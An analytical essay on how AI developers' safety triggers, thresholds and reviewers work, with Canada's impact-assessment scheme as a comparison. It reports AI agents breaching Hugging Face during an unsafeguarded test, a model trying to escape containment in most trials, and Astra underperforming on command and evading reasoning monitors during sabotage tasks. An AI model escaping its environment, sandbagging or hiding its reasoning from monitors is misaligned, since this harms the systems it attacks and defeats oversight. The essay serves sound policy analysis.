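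OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards would have prevented the attack. But capability thresholds depend on tests without safeguards, so a developer that uses such thresholds will regularly run its most dangerous models with the least protection. Those tests therefore need stronger containment than the finished product does.

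OpenAI's framework required protection against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of any model that had reached the High threshold for hacking, as GPT-5.6 Sol had. Tens of thousands of agents arguably count as large-scale use. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal products and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run that used tools.

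After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic looked for similar cases and found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, Axios reported.

The investigators had unusual access to OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits and read raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs, often using unreliable AI agents because there was so much of it. Their only payment was about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided which questions and dates they could cover, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later breach of its own infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing it removed was important to their conclusions.

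They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted a neutral body to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR has also called for further inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would examine whether particular training runs led the agents to behave this way, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

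### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI was still dealing with the attack when Astra, a different model that had taken no part in it, reached the strictest threshold in the company's framework.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
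| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced hacking functions restricted |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching its first conclusion, which it based on experts' opinions and a few days of tests. Waiting until it was sure would have delayed the company by 25 days.

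Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that some solutions had been in the training data, the same problem that made the invented Osprey look better at hacking than it was. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it turned new flaws in both into working attacks. The Critical threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, so deciding that these examples were enough took some judgement.

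**Safeguards against criminals.** OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still succeed. If 20 different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 83%. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts and restricts the most advanced hacking functions. A small group of testers got these functions first, and defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

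**Safeguards against Astra itself.** OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra some of the hardest tasks from the July test, along with a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason for caution is that models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

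OpenAI now applies a release trigger to internal use as well. An Astra model must pass tests of its behaviour before staff can use it, and at first only a limited group may do so.

OpenAI also began monitoring every internal use of Astra that involves tools. Automated systems check for signs of trouble and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting any. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The July agents attacked Hugging Face more than two days after their first messages, so a system like this could have stopped them if it had detected the danger. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the model, which may explain why OpenAI hadn't applied it everywhere before.

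OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses a weakness in this safeguard. The monitors rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test, it did so undetected. It could also sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that it had told Astra to do these things, and that in other tests Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor. But the result matters for the thresholds, because a model that hid its ability during testing might never cross one.

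### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's framework as a commitment to pause a model's development once the model reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused some of Astra's development and continued the rest under stricter controls. Whether OpenAI broke the commitment depends on when it took effect.

OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical until 1 September, by which time it believed the safeguards were good enough for release. If the promise applied only from then, it never required OpenAI to stop anything. But OpenAI has treated earlier models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were, and by that standard it should have halted Astra's development on 7 August. Even then, the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the necessary safeguards and controls. OpenAI published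 a list of new controls on 7 August, so it could have argued that a halt was required for only a few hours.

OpenAI therefore did more than its rule required on the narrowest reading, but less than most people would understand by "halt". OpenAI says it also met its separate requirement for safeguards during development.

It is also unclear how much of the pause the threshold caused. On 18 August, OpenAI linked the two-week pause in training to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September, it said it had paused this training after the attack to strengthen its systems. The effects clearly due to the threshold are narrower. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that did not meet the new requirements and extended monitoring to all Astra use with tools.

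Critics thought OpenAI's language exaggerated the slowdown. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that most research and product work had continued, and called OpenAI's term for the slowdown, "pacing", "deliberately fuzzy". OpenAI says the work caused great cost and delay, and that a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August. A complete freeze would also have stopped the safety research, which OpenAI moved to the secure systems first. A partial pause was probably the better choice, but nobody outside the company could check which projects had stopped.

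The restrictions also burden people who defend computer systems. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate security work, and even long tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra would keep some agencies and businesses from using it to fix their own weaknesses. Anthropic had faced the same trade-off with Mythos Preview and also chose to give selected defenders access first.

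### What Anthropic admitted in August

A week after the first Astra notice, Anthropic published its August Risk Report, which covered the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk that its models could cause catastrophe by acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model, which it called Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. It did not plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development in general.

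Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a role reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company. Anthropic replied that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed. The difference follows from the two policies, since Anthropic's now mainly commits the company to publishing an analysis when risks rise, which it did.

The report's most worrying admission was that one of Anthropic's existing safeguards had not covered its contractors. The company first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 133 million unfiltered conversations average about 400,000 a day over those 11 months.

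Contractors may be less dangerous than anonymous users because the company can identify them. Still, a large group of people had access without a safeguard that the company's policy treated as necessary. A developer could look for gaps like this by sending a forbidden request through every route into the model each week and checking that it is blocked. This would cost almost nothing and could have found the problem within days.

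Anthropic also reported that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is relevant to its threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the version of the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic responded to this doubt by publishing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, while OpenAI responded to similar doubt about Astra by restricting work on the model.

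For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the February edition with access to some non-public material. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The risk might still have been very low, but a reader without METR's access would have had trouble telling how weak the argument was.

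In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi describes going from scepticism about these reports to valuing them, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to. The praise depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". Punishing a company for each admission gives it more reason to leave things out, so it makes sense to give Anthropic some credit for disclosing the contractor problem while still asking why it lasted 11 months.

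### How the cases compare

| Case | What fired | How soon | What changed | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The company's judgement of its hacking ability | Before any public release | Access for over 50 organisations instead of the public | Partners could test the model; Anthropic was also in talks with US officials |
| Fable 5 | A government order | Three days after release | 19 days offline and a new classifier | Amazon, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards |
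| Hugging Face | No release trigger | OpenAI acted after the attack | A pause in risky runs, then stronger isolation and monitoring | METR and Redwood researchers, within limits set by OpenAI |
| Astra | A written capability threshold | 27 days before release | Some work paused, more monitoring, restricted hacking functions | Agencies and safety groups that OpenAI chose to work with |
| Contractor conversations | No known trigger | The gap lasted 11 months | Classifiers covered the conversations from April 2026 | The public learned of it from Anthropic four months later |

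Anthropic's judgement about Mythos Preview took effect as early as OpenAI's written threshold did for Astra. The written threshold had the advantage of letting outsiders compare what OpenAI did with what it had promised, and argue about the word "halt". Anthropic's condition for a wider release was that its safeguards be good enough, so outsiders had much less to compare when it released Fable 5 nine weeks later.

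Developers usually decided who could check their work. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay voluntarily, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also chose the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. The government's order on Fable 5 was the only decision a developer could not refuse, and it came with the least public explanation.

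Both companies found the danger they were looking for, exceptional hacking ability in a new model, before releasing the model. They were slower to notice problems where they had already accepted less protection or had not checked that the protection was working. The July agents were in a test and the unfiltered conversations came from contractors, so a trigger tied to public release would not have fired in either case.

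## How should triggers be combined, and who should act on them?

Anthropic and OpenAI held back Mythos Preview and Astra because of one feature, their exceptional hacking ability. Other models are harder to classify because they score high on one feature and low on the rest, so a developer needs a rule for deciding from several scores whether a model needs review. The developer also needs someone with the authority to act on that decision when the company would rather launch.

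### Averages, maximums and grids

A hypothetical family court uses an AI tool to advise its judge on custody disputes. On a scale from 1 to 4, reviewers rate the tool 4 for its effect on people's rights. They rate it 1 for gaps in human oversight, because the judge studies every file first, and 1 for reach, because the court hears 40 custody cases a year. Averaging the scores gives 2, which suggests a light review, but taking the highest gives 4, which suggests the deepest one.

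Giving rights more weight would fix this, but other risky systems could then miss a deep review. If a deep review starts at a score of 3, rights would need two-thirds of the total weight for the custody tool to qualify. With that weighting, a shopping agent that spends money unsupervised for ten million people would score only 2.

| System | Rights, oversight gaps, reach | Plain average | Two-thirds of the weight on rights | Highest score |
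|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody adviser | 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shopping agent | 1, 4, 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Tenant-ranking tool | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An average lets a low score on one feature make up for a high score on another, as a phone's good camera can make up for its short battery life. That works badly here, because a parent who wrongly loses custody is no better off for being one of only 40. But the judge's careful reading could prevent some of the wrong decisions, so it deserves some credit if the court has tested how often the judge catches the tool's mistakes.

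Under the second method, which NVIDIA uses, any one severe feature triggers a deep review. The custody adviser and the shopping agent both get one, but the tenant-ranking tool doesn't, even though it is fairly worrying in every respect. The rule also sends more systems to deep review each time reviewers add a feature. If 10% of systems score 4 on any given feature, and the scores are independent, 27% of systems will have at least one 4 among three features and 52% will have one among seven. A developer could deal with both problems by keeping the list of features short and letting two scores of 3 count as a 4.

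The third method, a matrix, gives each combination of scores its own result. A tool that scores 3 for rights might get a short check if people supervise it well and a deep review if they don't. Ashley Casovan, who worked on Canada's rules for automated decisions, suggested a similar matrix in parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, based on both the context of use and a standard assessment of high risk. With two features on a four-point scale, reviewers have to agree on results for 16 combinations, and a third feature raises that to 64.

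The best-known kind of matrix plots the likelihood of harm against its severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose "likely" starts at 10% and "severe" starts at $1 million. A 9% chance of losing $900 million then falls in a milder cell than an 11% chance of losing $1.1 million, even though its expected loss is about 670 times as large. Narrower bands would help, but the top severity band usually has no upper limit.

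These methods can be combined. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* lists systems that always need an assessment and systems that don't, and includes a screening step. An AI developer could similarly let any severe feature trigger a review, then use a matrix to decide its depth. This would avoid the need to agree on how many users should count as much as the loss of one right.

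### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has used a weighted score since 2019. Departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or help make administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 points, impact for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15 and the type of decision for 8. The impact questions cover effects on rights, health and income, among other things, as well as how long those effects last and whether they are reversible.

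Another 41 questions cover consultation and safeguards, such as audit trails and ways to appeal, and are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Human involvement | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system can decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
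| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one | The system can decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official who runs the programme, a deputy head is the top official in the department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The requirements in the table come from amendments proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no approval for the first two levels. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress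 on AI in government*.

As in OSFI's guideline for banks, a higher rating requires a more senior approver. Departments that use the Canadian tool must also publish their results. They complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

But a system with a severe impact can still get a low score. The worst possible answers to every question about impact would add up to 52 points, or 31% of the total. A system that scored nothing elsewhere would then be at Level II, where software can decide without a person. Few real systems that make decisions about people would score this low, because they would nearly always get more points for using personal data. Still, it is odd that using sensitive data can add more to the score than doing severe harm to someone. A rule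 that put any system with a very high impact score at Level III or above would keep these systems out of Level II.

The deduction for safeguards also means that a single point can change a system's level. For example, a benefits tool with a risk score of 95, or 56%, would be at Level III. It would stay there if the department earned 61 of the 77 points for safeguards, but a 62nd point would cut its score to 48% and move it to Level II, where the software may refuse claims without a person making the final decision. The same can happen to any system with a risk score between 51% and 58%. A system between 76% and 88% can drop from Level IV to Level III, and so avoid going before ministers.

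This gives departments a good reason to add safeguards, and 80% is a demanding target. But it also lets them use their own account of those safeguards to lower the level of review, which is the problem with any trigger based on residual risk. Adopting the safeguards required at each level doesn't lower the level again. It would be safer to give no deduction until the expert reviewers had tested the safeguards.

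Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is a bad rule for general-purpose models, whose suppliers often don't disclose their training data and methods. A department that asks Osprey's developer about these could get a higher score than one that never asks. Unknown answers should get the highest score instead, so that missing information leads to a review.

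### How well has the Canadian scheme worked?

The scheme started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reports that the Globe and Mail found departments had at first submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. A consultation document from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat counted more than 300 AI projects across 80% of federal institutions in 2019–20. Many of these projects probably made no decisions about people or came before the rules applied, so the gap between the two counts doesn't measure how many projects broke the rules.

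The government has since published a register of its AI systems, which officials compiled from the published assessments and other sources, such as access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The assessments alone evidently didn't give a full picture of the government's AI use, though some systems on the register would have been outside the directive's scope.

Research Money also reported criticism that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. Casovan said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that people wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one. A department could therefore know that its system was at Level III and needed testing, but not how good the results had to be. The World Privacy Forum (2024) found that the government had revised the requirements and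 scoring over time and that the officials in charge called the tool a work in progress.

At least some departments use the assessment to think about what their software will miss. One of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a machine-learning tool that helps staff decide which employment insurance claims need attention. Staff also manually check random claims where nobody expects the benefit to change. None of this evidence shows whether a high score has ever stopped a project, which would be the best test of the scheme.

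### When is a review worth its cost?

Every scoring scheme needs a cutoff, and Canada's 51% has no obvious justification beyond being just over half. A developer can derive a better one by comparing the harm a review would prevent with what the review costs. A review is worthwhile if:

p × d × H > C + B × t

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, d is the chance that the review finds and fixes it in time, and H is the harm the fault would otherwise do. C is the cost of the reviewers' work, B is the benefit people lose for each week of delay, and t is the number of weeks.

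Osprey's developer wants to let the assistant book and pay for travel. The developer estimates a 2% chance of a serious fault that would cost people $50 million. A three-week review would have a 60% chance of catching the fault. The reviewers would cost $150,000, and the feature is worth $100,000 a week to users and the company. The review would prevent an expected $600,000 of harm (0.02 × 0.6 × $50 million) and cost $450,000 including the delay, so the developer should run it. The review would break even if the chance of a fault were 1.5%.

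If the feature were worth $200,000 a week, the same review would cost $750,000 and would no longer be worthwhile. A shorter review might still be worthwhile. For example, a one-week review that cost $250,000 in total and caught 40% of faults would prevent $400,000 of harm.

The answer can change completely when nobody knows what a new capability can do. For example, an update might give Osprey an unfamiliar skill at persuading people to hand over passwords. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the skill is minor, in which case a fault would do $10 million of harm, and a 10% chance that it is major, in which case a fault would do $2 billion. The other numbers stay the same.

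The developer should review the model even though the skill is probably minor. The average harm across both possibilities is $209 million, so a $450,000 review would prevent about $2.5 million of harm. If the developer instead used its best guess of $10 million, it would calculate that a review prevents only $120,000 of harm, which doesn't seem worth the cost.

The developer might do better still by running a quick test first. If the test cost $50,000 including the delay and always identified a major skill correctly, the developer could run the full review only in the one case in ten that needed it. Its expected cost would fall from $450,000 to about $203,000, which includes $108,000 of harm that full reviews of minor skills would have prevented. But the saving disappears if the test misses more than about 10% of major skills, and few AI developers could currently show that a quick test of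 a new capability is that reliable.

The formula also supports making some triggers automatic. If a fault could do $100 billion of harm, the $450,000 review is worthwhile if the chance of that fault is above about one in 133,000. No developer can estimate a chance that small, so it makes little sense to argue about the estimate before each review.

Putting a monetary value on deaths or lost custody is uncomfortable, and most of the inputs are guesses, but the calculation helps show which guess matters most. In the password example, whether to review depends almost entirely on the 10% chance that the skill is major, so the developer should investigate that estimate first.

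The result also depends on whose costs the formula counts. If Osprey's developer expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm from the travel feature, the review would save the company $60,000, less than half of what it pays the reviewers. A company that sets its triggers by its own profits would skip a review that is clearly worthwhile for society as a whole.

### Expertise, independence and standing

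The Federal Reserve has a test for whether reviewers can resist this pressure. Its guidance for banks asks for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed, from its development through to its use. They need three things:

- enough expertise to judge the model
- enough independence to stay objective
- enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

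A reviewer who lacks either expertise or standing may achieve very little. Managers can ignore a good report from an expert who has no standing, and a powerful executive without expertise can't tell which models to stop. The Federal Reserve says the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank is organised. Having a separate review department is therefore not evidence of good review if its staff never force a change.

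OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does well on expertise, because its members are company leaders with different perspectives and it can consult outside specialists. It is weaker on the other two. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone they name, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, so someone who opposes a launch might be off the panel within a year.

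The chief executive or the person named also makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The framework says leaders can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI restricted Astra under this arrangement, which shows the arrangement can work when the leaders accept the evidence, but it offers much less protection when they don't, unless the board hears about the disagreement in time.

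Staff at OpenAI can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. That makes it harder for leaders to overrule the group quietly. The framework also promises to publish the reasoning behind major releases, but it doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to tell the public when its leaders have rejected the group's advice. Adding that requirement would place no burden on OpenAI when its leaders had followed the advice.

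Anthropic's 2025 policy had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The safety officer had more standing here than under OpenAI's arrangement, because the officer helped make the decision instead of only advising on it. The arrangement did less to make the decision independent, since both people making it worked for the company and one was also responsible for sales. The trust's new power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report helps make decisions more independent, but only if the trust uses it before a decision is made.

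Reviewers with a permanent veto might reject too many releases, because they would take the blame for a disaster but lose nothing from a delay. As a compromise, reviewers could hold a release for two weeks on their own authority. After that, the release could go ahead only if the board's committee overruled them in writing. An unnecessary hold on Osprey's travel feature would cost $200,000, which is a modest price for making sure the board hears the objection.

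A company that waits for a majority of reviewers to raise an alarm can miss far more dangers than one that lets any reviewer escalate. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a real danger, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, but two or more will notice it only 50% of the time. Letting any reviewer escalate also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 5% of harmless models, at least one will object to about 14% of them. It makes sense to let one person send a model to deeper review, and to require wider agreement before ending that review early.

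### How to spot a convenient score

Teams under pressure to launch can avoid a trigger without lying, by choosing the milder of two reasonable answers to each question and ending up just below the cutoff. In Canada, the same official is responsible for a programme and for completing its assessment. Under the 2024 proposal, expert reviewers would check the assessment as well as the system, but only from Level II upwards. A system that scores 24% therefore gets no expert review, and nobody outside the programme has to check whether it should have scored 27%.

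Published scores make this kind of behaviour easier to detect. If teams answer honestly, about as many systems should score just below a cutoff as just above it. If 30 systems scored between 46% and 50% and only six scored between 51% and 55%, inspectors would have good reason to recheck the 30. They could also check safeguard scores for a cluster of departments with exactly 62 points.

AI developers rarely publish enough scores for outsiders to do this, but an auditor working inside the company could. A company could also scale the review to the score, so that a score slightly below the cutoff led to a slightly smaller review rather than none. Teams would then gain little by slightly lowering a score to get under the cutoff.

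### Auditors by the end of December

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to bring in outside auditors. They signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists each company's commitments.

| What each company promised | By when |
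|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as "nonbinding". When the companies signed it, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

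The dates are close enough to be useful, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies must also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired that early could help improve the standards, but would then be judging a company against rules the auditor had helped write.

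The Federal Reserve's three tests also work well for judging these auditors. They may have the expertise, although people who can test the most advanced models are scarce and many already work for the developers. Their independence is more doubtful, because each company hires its own auditor and could replace a strict one. They will have standing only if their findings go straight to the board committee and the committee can delay a release.

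The scope of an audit will matter as much as who conducts it. According to the Federal Reserve, internal auditors at banks generally check whether the model reviewers are doing their job properly instead of repeating their work. An auditor of AI triggers could start the same way, by reading the records of every trigger that fired and checking what changed as a result.

That would miss the triggers that should have fired but didn't. If a developer made 60 updates in a year that set off no trigger, and six of them deserved a deeper review, an auditor who fully examined 15 chosen at random would have an 84% chance of finding at least one of the six. The auditor should choose the sample, because a company could leave out the releases it was worried about. OpenAI set the limits of the Hugging Face investigation, and an auditor working under similar limits should at least publish what the company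 refused to show.
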